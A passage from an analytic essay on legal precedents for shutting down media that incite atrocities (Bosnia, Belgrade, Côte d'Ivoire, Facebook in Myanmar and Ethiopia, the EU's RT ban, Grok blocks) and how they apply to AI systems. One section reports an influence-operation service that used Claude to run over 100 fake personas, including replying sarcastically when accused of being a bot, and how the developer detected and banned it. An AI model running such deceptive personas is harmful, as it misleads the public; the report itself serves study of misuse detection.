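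The Dayton Accords ended the war in 1995. Bosnia, Croatia and Yugoslavia agreed to admit a NATO-led force, later called SFOR, and a civilian High Representative to oversee the peace. Foreign donors first tried to compete with the nationalist stations by setting up a radio network before the 1996 elections. It covered only 40% of Bosnia's territory and none of Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of the country, where the authorities blocked it. A new television network went on air a few days before the vote but didn't reach Republika Srpska either, and the nationalist leaders won the elections.

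In May 1997, the governments overseeing Bosnia's peace agreement met in Sintra, Portugal, and declared that the High Representative could suspend any media outlet in "persistent and blatant contravention" of the agreement's letter or spirit. Bosnia's elected officials did not have to sign the declaration.

The High Representative, Carlos Westendorp, soon used this power against SRT, the Bosnian Serb broadcaster. Allies of the wartime leader Radovan Karadžić ran it from the town of Pale, and in August it broadcast footage comparing SFOR soldiers to Nazis. US troops took over one of its transmitters that month and gave it back after SRT promised, among other things, to stop inflammatory reporting about SFOR. In late September, SRT introduced a press conference by Louise Arbour, chief prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal, with a commentary that called the tribunal a political instrument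 biased against Serbs. SRT apologised and agreed to show the press conference uncut. Westendorp's office considered this "too little too late", according to OHR's *NATO Secretary-General and SACEUR at the request of the HR authorised SFOR* (1997).

On October 1, SFOR troops occupied four SRT transmitters. In *Statement by the Secretary General, Dr. Javier Solana on the SFOR Operation*, NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana (1997), cited earlier decisions by NATO's governing council and the Sintra declaration as authority. He said the aim was to make the media meet professional standards and fully support the goals of the Dayton settlement. That evening, OHR reported that the transmitters would now carry programmes from a rival studio in Banja Luka. The studio's staff supported Biljana Plavšić, Karadžić's main opponent, whom Western governments backed.

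SRT's staff in Pale were back on air about two weeks later. They had disconnected the Banja Luka signal from a transmitter that SFOR did not control, and were broadcasting from military vehicles. NATO sent a Commando Solo aircraft to jam them, and an unexplained explosion destroyed another transmitter they relied on. By the end of October, viewers in eastern Bosnia could watch only Banja Luka's programmes, which Western governments were sending by satellite at a cost of half a million dollars. In November, Karadžić's supporters opened another broadcasting centre in the east. NATO left them alone because they were not interfering with Banja Luka's signal.

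SFOR kept SRT's Pale studio off most screens for several months, which was more or less what the High Representative wanted. It returned the transmitters in spring 1998, after elections had produced a new government. It is unclear whether the operation prevented any violence.

Russia, Bosnian Serb leaders and press freedom groups outside Bosnia all objected to the seizure. Even Plavšić, who agreed that SRT had broken its promises, asked Westendorp to let the Pale studio resume broadcasting. Price thinks the outsiders' authority came mainly from the consent of the governments that signed the Dayton Accords, and he treats that consent as a limited invitation. He objects more to how they used their authority, because the Sintra standard was vague, SRT had no formal hearing or means of appeal, and the reasons for acting kept changing. He also points out that the seizure affected an election struggle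 between two Serb factions more directly than it did any conflict between ethnic groups.

The final trigger was a biased introduction to a press conference, which is far less serious than a call to kill people. Westendorp had wider concerns about SRT, but within five months a power that governments had justified as necessary to protect a fragile peace was being used against unfair journalism.

### Bombing Serbian state television

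NATO went much further in Serbia in 1999, when it bombed Yugoslavia, without a Security Council mandate, over the treatment of Kosovo's Albanians. At 2:20 a.m. on April 23, it deliberately hit the main studio of the state broadcaster RTS in central Belgrade. A committee appointed by the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) estimated in its 2000 *Final Report to the Prosecutor* that between 10 and 17 people died. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* puts the toll at 16 wounded and at least 16 dead, and estimates that at least 120 civilians were working in the building. RTS was broadcasting again about three hours later.

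NATO claimed that the station was a military target. One of its officers, Colonel Konrad Freytag, said the attack was part of a policy to disrupt Yugoslavia's command network and weaken its "propaganda apparatus". The laws of war allow attacks only on objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A building that relays orders to troops can meet this test, but the ICTY committee doubted that a station could meet it merely by broadcasting propaganda that kept up the morale of soldiers and the public.

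The committee nevertheless recommended no investigation, because it accepted that NATO had mainly aimed to disrupt military communications and that stopping propaganda was secondary. The prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, announced that she would not pursue NATO. Amnesty then called the attack a war crime, as Democracy Now!'s *NATO's War Crimes in Yugoslavia* reported. In *Targeting and Proportionality during the NATO Bombing Campaign against Yugoslavia*, the lawyer W. J. Fenrick (2001) was more cautious, but concluded that NATO appeared to have treated a wider range of objects, RTS in particular, as military targets than was traditional.

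Relatives of some of the dead sued NATO members in the European Court of Human Rights. In 2001, the court declared the case inadmissible because the victims had not been within those countries' jurisdiction. It did not decide whether the bombing was lawful.

The committee added that a station used to incite crimes, as in Rwanda, could become a legitimate target. This would be weak support for a government trying to justify bombing a data centre, because the committee was advising a prosecutor and its remark concerned a war already under way. Even in war, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Killing at least ten people to take a station off the air for three hours is hard to defend if the purpose was to silence it.

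### The Security Council and Côte d'Ivoire

In November 2004, Côte d'Ivoire's government broke a ceasefire by attacking rebels in the north, and state radio and television began broadcasting hostile messages about foreigners living in the country. An opposition journalist told Human Rights Watch that the broadcasts portrayed foreigners as rebel supporters and contributed to an atmosphere of revenge. Jean-Paul Dahily, who led a crisis committee running the state broadcaster, RTI, said that in a crisis public media should serve the republic's institutions "and not the enemy".

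The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Security Council resolution 1572* on November 15, 2004. The resolution demanded that the authorities in Côte d'Ivoire stop all broadcasts "inciting hatred, intolerance and violence" and asked the UN mission there to monitor them more closely. It imposed an arms embargo immediately and threatened to add travel bans and asset freezes a month later, including for anyone who publicly incited hatred and violence.

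The mission reported the next day that national radio and television were airing peace messages, a marked change in tone from their recent broadcasts, according to UN News' *UN reports improvement in Côte d'Ivoire conflict with hate messages ending* (2004). This happened without anyone interfering with a transmitter. It is hard to tell how much the resolution contributed, though, because the UN's adviser on genocide prevention had just warned that the situation could go to the International Criminal Court, and the arms embargo gave the government another reason to cooperate.

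The improvement did not last. On December 16, the UN Security Council again demanded an end to incitement, and the African Union later asked the Ivorian authorities to guarantee RTI's neutrality. In January 2006, supporters of the president took over the broadcaster and used it to rally crowds against the UN. In February 2006, almost fifteen months after the original threat, the Council's sanctions committee froze the assets of three men, including the youth leader Charles Blé Goudé, whom it accused of inciting violence.

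This is the least intrusive of these interventions and has the clearest legal authority. It depended on the government controlling the broadcaster and wanting to avoid sanctions. An anonymous operator running an AI model on a private machine would have much less to fear from a Council resolution, at least until someone identified them.

### The doctrine of information intervention

Jamie Metzl, a former UN human rights officer, coined the term "information intervention" in a 1997 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He proposed a permanent UN unit that would monitor media in places at risk of mass violence, broadcast peaceful messages and, in extreme cases, jam stations. This would give governments an option between issuing statements and sending an army. He believed jamming RTLM and replacing its broadcasts with calls for peace would have made a significant difference. Zehle (2004) notes that this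 is still disputed.

Critics asked who would choose which stations to jam. Jim Mann argued in his Los Angeles Times column, *U.N. Hate-Radio Jamming Would Send Wrong Signal*, that a UN jamming team would help governments that wanted to jam broadcasts for worse reasons. The director of Radio Free Asia, a US-funded station, told him that China would ask the UN to jam American programmes. Mann preferred competing broadcasts and prosecutions. Competing broadcasts can be slow, as Bosnia's alternative networks show, and RTLM's founders went on trial only years after the genocide.

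Price broadens the doctrine to include seizing transmitters, forcing stations to broadcast corrections and rebuilding a country's whole system of media regulation. He insists on legal authority, clear standards and a fair way of applying them, because outsiders who ignore the law can't credibly ask a broadcaster to respect it. He warns that each closure blurs the line between intervention and censorship and gives other governments an excuse to close stations too.

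In *Forging peace*, Mark Thompson repeats a story from Bosnia that he presents as hearsay. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, was supposedly reading transcripts of a press briefing on September 29, 1997, when he noticed a UN spokesman's complaint about SRT's coverage of the tribunal. His troops seized the transmitters two days later. If the story is true, a general's reading took the place of a formal complaints procedure. SRT had to accept far-reaching changes to how it was run to get the transmitters back, so the seizure also gave outsiders leverage over the station's future.

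In *Information interventions and social media*, Giovanni De Gregorio and Nicole Stremlau (2021) ask whether the doctrine of information intervention can work online. They think it can help governments adapt the law, including R2P, to hate speech and disinformation on social media. But they see important differences from mass media in scale and accountability. Mass media have identifiable editors and owners, while a social media company carries posts by millions of people. The company can help an intervention by removing material, or obstruct it by refusing.

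De Gregorio and Stremlau therefore want accountable content moderation to be central to any online intervention. They propose Information Intervention Councils within regional or international organisations, which would give interventions a regular procedure and help prevent excessive interference with sovereignty and human rights. They acknowledge that it would be hard to decide who takes part, deal with an escalating conflict and make the councils' guidelines effective. The Ivorian case suggests that quick action might be possible, since the UN Security Council acted within two weeks of the government's attack, but its members were unanimous.

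### How an AI system differs from a transmitter

SFOR took SRT's transmitters and kept most of its viewers from seeing it for months. NATO destroyed part of RTS's main studio, but the station was back on air in three hours. Targeting transmitters rather than a studio probably contributed to the longer disruption, though SFOR's troops on the ground may also explain some of it.

An AI system that writes posts or makes videos is more like the studio, and the platforms that carry them are like the transmitters. An operator with an open-weight model may recover from losing a server as quickly as RTS recovered from the bombing. Losing platform accounts does more to cut off the audience, although accounts are far easier to replace than transmitters. The comparison works less well for a chatbot that talks to people directly, because it both produces and delivers the message.

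A radio station also has listeners who only want music or football, but a commercial AI model may serve millions of people in countries that have nothing to do with the conflict. Shutting down the whole service to stop one operator would do far more collateral damage than jamming RTLM would have. Closing only that operator's account avoids this and is more precise than any option SFOR had, but only a company that hosts the model can do it.

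An AI system's output is also harder to monitor than a broadcast. The UN mission in Côte d'Ivoire could judge RTI's output by watching television. Price warned in 2000 that monitoring encrypted or closed websites would threaten privacy, and a chatbot's conversations can be just as hidden. Outsiders who disabled such a system might not be able to tell whether the incitement had stopped or moved elsewhere.

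The rule on harmful interference protects radio services, so it would matter less for an AI system than it did for radio broadcasts in 1994. Disabling a server over the internet would not normally break the rule, though jamming the server's satellite link could. A state that acted would still have to deal with the host state's sovereignty.

The precedents help least if an AI system runs in a third country that has no part in the conflict. RTLM, SRT, RTS and RTI were all based in the country where the violence was happening, though some of the servers that the United States attacked in its cyber campaign against Islamic State media were in third countries. Bosnia could consent to foreign troops occupying transmitters on its own territory, but not to their entering a building in Austria.

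## What do takedowns by the companies themselves establish?

A company that runs a platform or an AI service can cut off an operator abroad without entering another country or asking its government, because users accept terms that let the company close their accounts for violations. Facebook used this power in 2018 against the commander whose troops had carried out the genocide of the Rohingya, and AI developers now use it against influence campaigns. These takedowns show what a willing company can do, but they don't give a government the right to do the same when the company refuses or no company is in control.

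### Facebook's removals in Myanmar in 2018

BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned, reported that about 20 million people in Myanmar used Facebook in mid-2018, although the company had no staff, offices or data there. The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar wrote that year that for most users "Facebook is the Internet".

Campaigners and academics had long warned that anti-Rohingya posts could lead to mass violence. The researcher Raymond Serrato later analysed 15,000 posts from a Facebook group of 55,000 supporters of Ma Ba Tha, an extremist Buddhist movement. Interactions rose by 200% on August 24 and 25, 2017, as the military's clearance operations were beginning. In March 2018 a UN investigator said that people had used Facebook to incite violence and hatred against the Rohingya (Reuters, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, 2018).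 Reuters itself found more than 1,000 posts calling for attacks on Muslims. On the day Reuters published them in August 2018, Facebook admitted that it had not been proactive enough (Fortune, 2018).

On August 27, the UN mission called for senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It described Facebook's response to hate speech as "slow and ineffective", though improved in recent months. Hours later, Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and the military's television network, Myawady. A company spokeswoman told reporters that Facebook had never before banned a country's military or political leaders, and that those banned could not appeal (Firstpost). Facebook carried out two more rounds of removals that year and added them to its original announcement (Facebook 2018).

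| Date in 2018 | What Facebook removed | Followers | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 27–28 | 52 Pages, 18 accounts and 1 Instagram account | Almost 12 million | Human rights abuses by the owners (6 Pages); hidden links to the military (46 Pages) |
| October 15 | 13 Pages and 10 accounts | About 1.35 million | Hidden links to the military |
| December 18 | 425 Pages, 17 groups, 135 accounts and 15 Instagram accounts | About 2.5 million | Hidden links to the military |

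The August removals came a year and two days after the main clearance operations began. They may have affected the military's later propaganda, but they came too late to protect the people whom soldiers killed or drove out in 2017.

Most of the removals also had little to do with hate speech. Facebook took down the larger group of Pages because they posed as independent news, entertainment or beauty sites while secretly promoting the military. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) reports that, of the 43 Pages it studied, Facebook had removed 37 for misrepresenting who ran them and six over human rights violations. Yet these Pages carried the hate speech that the ICJ later weighed as evidence of genocidal intent.

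A rule against deception has practical advantages. The same material often appeared on several of the military's Pages within minutes, and a company can detect that pattern without deciding whether a post in Burmese amounts to incitement. The rule would also cover a network of AI-written personas, whatever they posted. But it wouldn't stop a general who spreads hatred under his own name, and it applies equally to a deceptive campaign for a harmless cause. Most of what Facebook did in 2018 is therefore a precedent for acting against fake identities and has little bearing on incitement to atrocity crimes.

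#### What the commissioned assessment added

BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights, concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. BSR consulted about 60 people during two visits to Myanmar. Facebook paid for the assessment, but BSR kept editorial control. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted BSR's conclusion on Facebook's behalf.

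Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) calls BSR's study "anodyne" and disputes press reports that treated it as a confession. The UN mission had asked for a thorough, independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence and discrimination offline. BSR did not attempt one, and stated that its assessment was not a fact-finding mission. It did warn that the August bans on the generals would affect Facebook's ability to carry out some of its recommendations inside Myanmar.

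Facebook improved quickly once it spent money on the problem. By November 2018 it had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages. In the last quarter of 2017, its own systems found only 13% of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar, and users reported the rest. By the third quarter of 2018, its systems were finding 63%. None of this required new legal powers, so the company could have done much of it before the killings.

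### The wider ban after the 2021 coup

Facebook did not keep Myanmar's military off its platform for long. Jenny Domino, a lawyer with the International Commission of Jurists, writes in Just Security (2021) that Myawady, banned in 2018, later returned. In June 2020 the military, known as the Tatmadaw, also set up an official page called the Tatmadaw True News Information Team. The page spread false claims of election fraud, which the generals used to justify seizing power on February 1, 2021.

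On February 11, Facebook reduced the distribution of military pages that kept spreading misinformation. It also closed the channel through which Myanmar's government agencies could ask it to remove content. On February 24, it banned all remaining military accounts and military-controlled media, and stopped military-linked companies from advertising. In December, it extended the ban to those companies' pages. Ministries providing essential services, such as health and education, could stay on the platform.

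Facebook (2021) gave four reasons for the February ban: the military's history of severe abuses and the risk of more, its repeated violations of the platform's rules, further violations since the coup, and the greater danger that online threats would lead to violence. Domino replies that the first two reasons applied long before the coup, and that the other two applied equally in its first and third weeks. The junta had blocked Facebook by February 24, although many people still reached it through virtual private networks.

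The 2021 ban went much further than the earlier removals because it applied to the military as an institution, regardless of what each account posted. Closing an account permanently is the most severe penalty a platform has, and human rights standards call for the least restrictive measure that will work. Domino nevertheless thinks a complete ban had been justified for years, given the amount of evidence against the military.

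Facebook relied on a 2019 report by the UN mission on the military's economic interests to decide which businesses to ban, which gave its decision a better basis than its own opinion of the generals. But the company still had to make political judgments that governments usually make. It stopped taking requests from the authorities in power while giving extra protection to the leaders they had deposed. Few people outside the junta would object to that in Myanmar, but such a choice would be much harder to defend in a civil war with atrocities on several sides. Even in Myanmar, some human rights activists had criticised Facebook's bans on certain armed groups, as DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020) mentions.

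### Ethiopia and the claims against Meta

Facebook again had plenty of warning during the 2020–2022 war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Almost a year before the war, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, had urged social media companies to set up channels through which Ethiopian civil society could report dangerous content quickly. Gathimba (2026) writes in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing posts, because removal would have hurt its measures of user engagement. One of Facebook's local partners said that when it reported harmful posts, Facebook staff answered that they were not "arbiters of truth".

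In October 2021, Facebook users began accusing Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, of links to the Tigrayan rebels. They called him a snake, and some complained that the posts were warning him when people should be acting. About three weeks later, on November 3, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026) reports that his son, Abrham Meareg, says he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts, which included his father's photograph and address.

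Unlike the generals' propaganda, these posts identified one man and where he lived. Removing them might have hidden him from some of the people looking for him, though no one can know whether he would have survived. His son had already explained the danger, so no UN report was needed to see it.

#### The case in Kenya

In December 2022, Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, sued Meta in Kenya. Fisseha was an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International whom posts had falsely called a rebel agent. The plaintiffs allege that Facebook's algorithms promoted violent posts. They want Meta to set up a $2.4 billion restitution fund, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*.

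Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company that is not registered in Kenya. It also argued that the dispute was contractual and so, under Facebook's terms of service, belonged in a US court. The High Court rejected these arguments in April 2025. The judges held that the case had enough of a connection to Kenya because a contractor in Nairobi was reviewing Facebook content when it began. They also found that the case raised important questions about fundamental rights online.

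More than a year and a half later, the court had still not heard the main claims. It scheduled a hearing for November 12, 2026, on Meta's objections to new evidence that the plaintiffs wanted to add. The court has not found Meta liable for anything. The jurisdiction ruling still matters because a court in one African country has agreed to consider what a US company owed people in another.

Meta's argument about its contract also has an obvious weakness, because a person endangered by a post may never have agreed to Facebook's terms or even had an account. But the ruling could discourage companies from hiring moderators in the countries that need them most, since the review centre brought Meta within the court's jurisdiction. The same reasoning would have given a court in Myanmar little basis for jurisdiction, because the company had no staff there.

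#### The Rohingya claims

Rohingya refugees sued Facebook for $150 billion in late 2021. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the refugees' lawyers asked the California court to apply Myanmar's law on that question. No court has since held the company liable. Solomon notes that Meta remains unaccountable for its part in the spread of anti-Rohingya hatred, even after the ICJ's ruling against Myanmar.

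Amnesty International's *The social atrocity* concludes that Meta's algorithms actively promoted incitement, that the company contributed substantially to the harm and that it owes the Rohingya a remedy. Those findings aren't legally binding, but if a court accepted them, the case would depend on what Meta did to spread the posts as well as its failure to remove them. An AI developer would have even more trouble presenting itself as a mere carrier, because its model writes the text.

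### What changed in January 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would allow more speech to avoid removing legitimate posts by mistake. It would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, focus its automated systems on illegal content and the most serious violations, and rely more on users to report less serious ones.

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) uses Meta's own figures to show that removals fell sharply worldwide between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. Deletions for violence and incitement dropped from 11.5 million to 1.4 million, and deletions for hateful conduct from 12.2 million to 2.5 million. The old system made many mistakes, so some of the posts Facebook now leaves up may be ones it should never have deleted. The figures can't show how much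 of the fall comes from correcting those mistakes.

The same organisation tested what this might mean in Myanmar. Between August 2025 and July 2026 it collected 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international standards. Over half targeted the Rohingya. A month after the researchers found them, 132 were gone, although some users may have deleted their own posts. The researchers then reported the other 100 through Facebook's ordinary system and appealed when it rejected their reports, but 84 were still online after that.

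Half of the decisions on reports took at least four days, and half of those on appeals took at least six and a half. Many rejections arrived exactly 96, 120 or 156 hours after submission, which suggests that Facebook may have closed some complaints automatically when they reached a deadline. Human Rights Myanmar could not confirm this. It does not claim that the new policy caused the results, because it chose the posts itself and has no comparable figures from before 2025.

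The researchers left the most dangerous posts out of the study because they reported those immediately. The sample still included a few posts that they classed as inciting imminent physical harm, and all of these stayed online. These posts are too few to support a general conclusion, but delays of several days in removing this kind of post could lead to the most deaths. A state at risk that plans to rely on the ordinary complaints system should probably arrange a direct contact at the company before a crisis begins.

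### How AI developers find and ban operators

AI developers can see an operator's instructions as well as the finished posts, an advantage Facebook lacked in Myanmar. OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models since 2024, including by the Russian, Iranian and Chinese campaigns described earlier. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, also publishes such reports, and in April 2025 it described a commercial service that ran influence campaigns for several political clients at once.

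The operator created more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook, each with its own political views, and kept their profiles in structured files. When a real person posted something relevant, the operator's software passed the post to Claude. Claude decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, according to what the client wanted. It then wrote the comments in the persona's language and style, and prepared prompts for image-making tools. If other users accused a persona of being a bot, Claude was instructed to have it reply with humour or sarcasm.

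Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse, and tools that summarise large numbers of conversations so its investigators can look for patterns without reading every one. It used these to trace the accounts behind the service and banned them. By then the personas had interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their posts had gone viral. Anthropic thought the campaigns resembled those that governments run, but could not confirm who was paying.

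The ban took away the model that had been running the personas. It did not delete the personas, which only X and Facebook could do, and the operator could have connected the same software to another company's model. The campaigns also promoted fairly moderate political views, so the case is weak evidence of how a developer would respond to calls for killing. It does show that a company can detect a coordinated operation from requests that look harmless one at a time. But to do this, the company has to monitor what its customers write, and those customers include journalists and activists who have good reason to fear surveillance.

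Each company also chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can rarely check how many campaigns it missed or how long an operator was active before the ban. Governments therefore can't use these reports to estimate how likely the next operator is to get caught.

A developer can't take any of these steps when an open-weight model runs on a private machine, because it never sees the requests. Some developers still set licence conditions. Meta, for example, forbids using its Llama models to promote violence and may end the licence of anyone who does. But ending a licence doesn't stop the software from running, and an anonymous operator is unlikely to worry about a lawsuit. Other developers have released models under standard open-source licences with no such condition, as DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025.

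Other companies in the chain can still enforce their own terms. For example, Meta can't switch off the copies of Llama that the CopyCop network runs, but other companies can take down the network's websites.

### Do company takedowns count as precedent?

In international law, a custom becomes binding when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires or permits it. Facebook's ban on Min Aung Hlaing was the act of a private company, so it was not state practice. The International Law Commission stated in its 2018 conclusions on customary law that the conduct of private actors does not itself create such rules, though it may help in assessing what states do.

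Facebook also needed no exception from the rule of non-intervention, because that rule restrains states. Its authority to remove accounts came from its terms of service, which a government can't rely on to act itself. If a government asks a company to close an account and the company agrees, the company is still acting under its contract with the user. When a government orders a removal, however, it is using its own legal authority.

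Facebook's removals do not prove that the law allows a state to disable a server abroad. A state could cite them only as evidence for narrower claims, such as that a company was able to act or that closing accounts would have been less intrusive.

There is a serious case for giving takedowns more weight than this, starting with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, companies should avoid contributing to abuses, look for risks in advance and use their influence over others who cause harm. The principles create no new legal obligations, but they have affected what companies do. In 2018 the UN mission said that platforms in Myanmar should base their moderation on international human rights law, a recommendation reproduced in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*. BSR used the Guiding Principles for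 its assessment and advised Facebook to adopt a human rights policy. Facebook cited the principles when it banned the military in February 2021, and adopted the policy the following month. According to Meta's *Impact Assessment for Myanmar*, BSR's recommendations shaped how the company now handles human rights.

People affected by atrocity crimes have come to expect this conduct. The day before the ICJ ruled in November 2026, the Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) called on platforms to act against repeat offenders, moderate better in minority languages and preserve evidence, which careless removals can destroy. Facebook kept the data from its 2018 removals and began giving some of it to UN investigators in 2020. A company that has done these things in one country will find it harder to argue that they are impossible in another.

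Courts can also turn such expectations into legal duties. In 2021, a Dutch court used the Guiding Principles to help decide what care the oil company Shell owed the public over its carbon emissions. In 2024, an appeals court cancelled the emissions target the first court had set, but accepted that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions. The Kenyan judges might also use the Principles to decide what Meta owed Meareg Amare.

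This argument is convincing about what companies should do. Regular requests and removals could make it normal for a hosting company to close an operator's account when the UN or another credible body warns of atrocity crimes. A government making such a request would then be asking the company to follow an accepted standard, so other governments would have less reason to call the request interference.

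The argument is much weaker as a basis for state power. Even if every company accepted a duty to close such accounts, that would not entitle a government to break into the servers of one that refused. The expectation that companies will close them is also less settled than the Myanmar removals suggest. Facebook has acted late, brought back a network it had banned and treated Ethiopia differently from Myanmar. Its deletions for violence and incitement fell by almost 90% within a year of Zuckerberg's announcement, and no government or court had to approve the change.

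## How far can a government's order or block reach?

A government can make laws about what people do anywhere in the world, but it can normally enforce them only on its own territory. So if a company refuses to close an operator's account, the government's next step depends on what it controls at home. That may be the networks that carry the service, the company's local office and bank account, or the supply of models and chips.

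### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish the authority to make rules (jurisdiction to prescribe) from the authority to make people obey them (jurisdiction to enforce). Enforcement can mean arresting someone, seizing property or switching off a machine.

The classic case arose in 1926, when the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship in international waters and eight Turkish people died. Police in Constantinople arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France complained to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, that Türkiye had no right to try him. The judges split six to six in 1927, and their president's casting vote decided the case for Türkiye. The court held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to conduct abroad, but that a state may not exercise its power "in any form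 in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or custom permits it.

Most lawyers now think the judges overstated states' freedom to make rules, and expect a state to have a genuine connection with the conduct, such as harm on its territory or the nationality of the offender. A state would easily meet that test if a foreign AI system were urging people to kill its citizens. It could make running such a system a crime and arrest the operator at one of its own airports. It could not send police to a data centre abroad, because the limit on enforcement still stands.

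An order to a foreign company is harder to classify, because no official crosses a border but the company has to act abroad. For example, a court in one country might tell a company in another to delete a post everywhere. If the company refuses, the court can punish it only through people, money or business within the court's reach, so an order is most useful to a government when the company wants to keep what it has in that country.

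### Blocks at home

Instead of giving orders to a foreign service, a state can order its own network companies not to carry it. The European Union did this on March 1, 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, when it used sanctions to ban the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Companies could not broadcast the outlets' content or "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute" to its broadcast (Radel-Cormann, 2022, *General Court judgment T-125/22 dismissing RT France's action for annulment*). Satellite, cable and internet companies in the EU had to obey, so the EU did not need Moscow's cooperation.

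RT France, based near Paris, asked the EU's General Court to annul the ban, but lost in July 2022. The Court of Justice of the European Union published the judges' reasons in a press summary, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-125/22* (2022). RT France argued that the EU had no power to impose the ban, since France had its own broadcasting regulator. The judges replied that the EU has wide discretion in foreign policy and could apply a ban more uniformly than 27 governments acting separately. RT France also complained that nobody had heard its side beforehand. The judges thought the outbreak of war made immediate action essential, and noted that the company could challenge the ban in court afterwards.

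On freedom of expression, the judges accepted as legitimate the EU's aims of protecting its public order from a systematic propaganda campaign and pressing Russia to end the war. They found enough concrete and consistent evidence that RT France had justified the invasion, and considered the ban proportionate. Inforrm (2022), a media law blog, adds that the judges took account of what RT France could still do, including research, interviews and broadcasting outside the EU.

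The judges also relied on the ban being temporary. It was due to end on July 31, 2022, but the EU had also said it would last until the aggression against Ukraine stopped. Critics point out this inconsistency in the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's *RT France v. Council* (2022). The EU has since extended the ban repeatedly. In March 2025, the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2025) rejected another challenge, from three Dutch internet companies.

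The ban concerned support for a war, not calls to massacre civilians. Baade, in *EU Sanctions Against Propaganda for War*, argues that the only viable justification for it is the prohibition of war propaganda, which appears alongside the rule on incitement in Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The court's reasoning could extend fairly easily to a government's use of an AI system to call for mass killing, which is more dangerous than slanted television. It would apply less well to an anonymous operator, because much of the case against RT France depended on Russia's funding and control. A European block would also do almost nothing to protect intended victims in Sudan.

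#### Grok in Türkiye, Indonesia and Malaysia

Several governments have already restricted an AI chatbot. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in its own app and posts from an account on Musk's social network, X. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content on July 9, 2025, because it had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the country's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and religious values. Turkish Minute's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security* reports that 50 posts were blocked. Türkiye's internet law allows such orders on many grounds. OSW's *Discipline and punish* (2025) lists threats to life, obscenity, gambling and violations of personal rights among them.

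In September, a court went further and ordered a block on Grok's whole X account. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports that the court relied on Article 8/A of the internet law, which covers national security and public order. When Nazli (2025) reported the order on September 11 in *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*, X had not complied and people in Türkiye could still see the account. Internet providers can't easily block the account themselves. They can tell that a customer is connected to X, but encryption hides which account the customer is reading, so they would have to block all of X.

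Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026 after users generated sexual images of real people with it. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the aim was to protect the public from "fake pornographic content" (Nusca, 2026, *Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily restrict Grok*). Malaysia also instructed lawyers to start legal proceedings, but restored access after nearly two weeks, when the platform confirmed new safety measures (The Jakarta Post, 2026). Indonesia restored access on February 1 after X committed in writing to prevent misuse. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that the ministry kept the right to suspend the service again.

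| Measure | Trigger | Legal basis | Duration | Outcome | Did it concern incitement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on RT and Sputnik | Support for the invasion of Ukraine | EU sanctions | Since March 2022, with repeated extensions | General Court upheld it | No, but it concerned war propaganda |
| Türkiye's block on 50 Grok posts | Insults to political leaders and religious values | Court order under the internet law | From July 2025, with no fixed term | Court blocked only part of Grok's output | No |
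| Türkiye's block on Grok's X account | National security and public order | Article 8/A of the internet law | Ordered in September 2025 | X had not complied when the order became known | Not on the reasons reported |
| Indonesia's block on Grok | Sexual deepfakes | Rules for online services | January 10 to February 1, 2026 | Access restored on conditions | No |
| Malaysia's block on Grok | Sexual deepfakes | Communications law | Nearly two weeks from January 11, 2026 | Access restored after promises from X | No |

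The two Southeast Asian blocks seem to have worked as a bargaining tool, since X made promises to both governments within about three weeks. But they may not have been the main reason X acted, because governments in Europe and Asia had condemned the same images and the EU had opened an investigation. X also stood to lose customers, which a militia running a chatbot would not.

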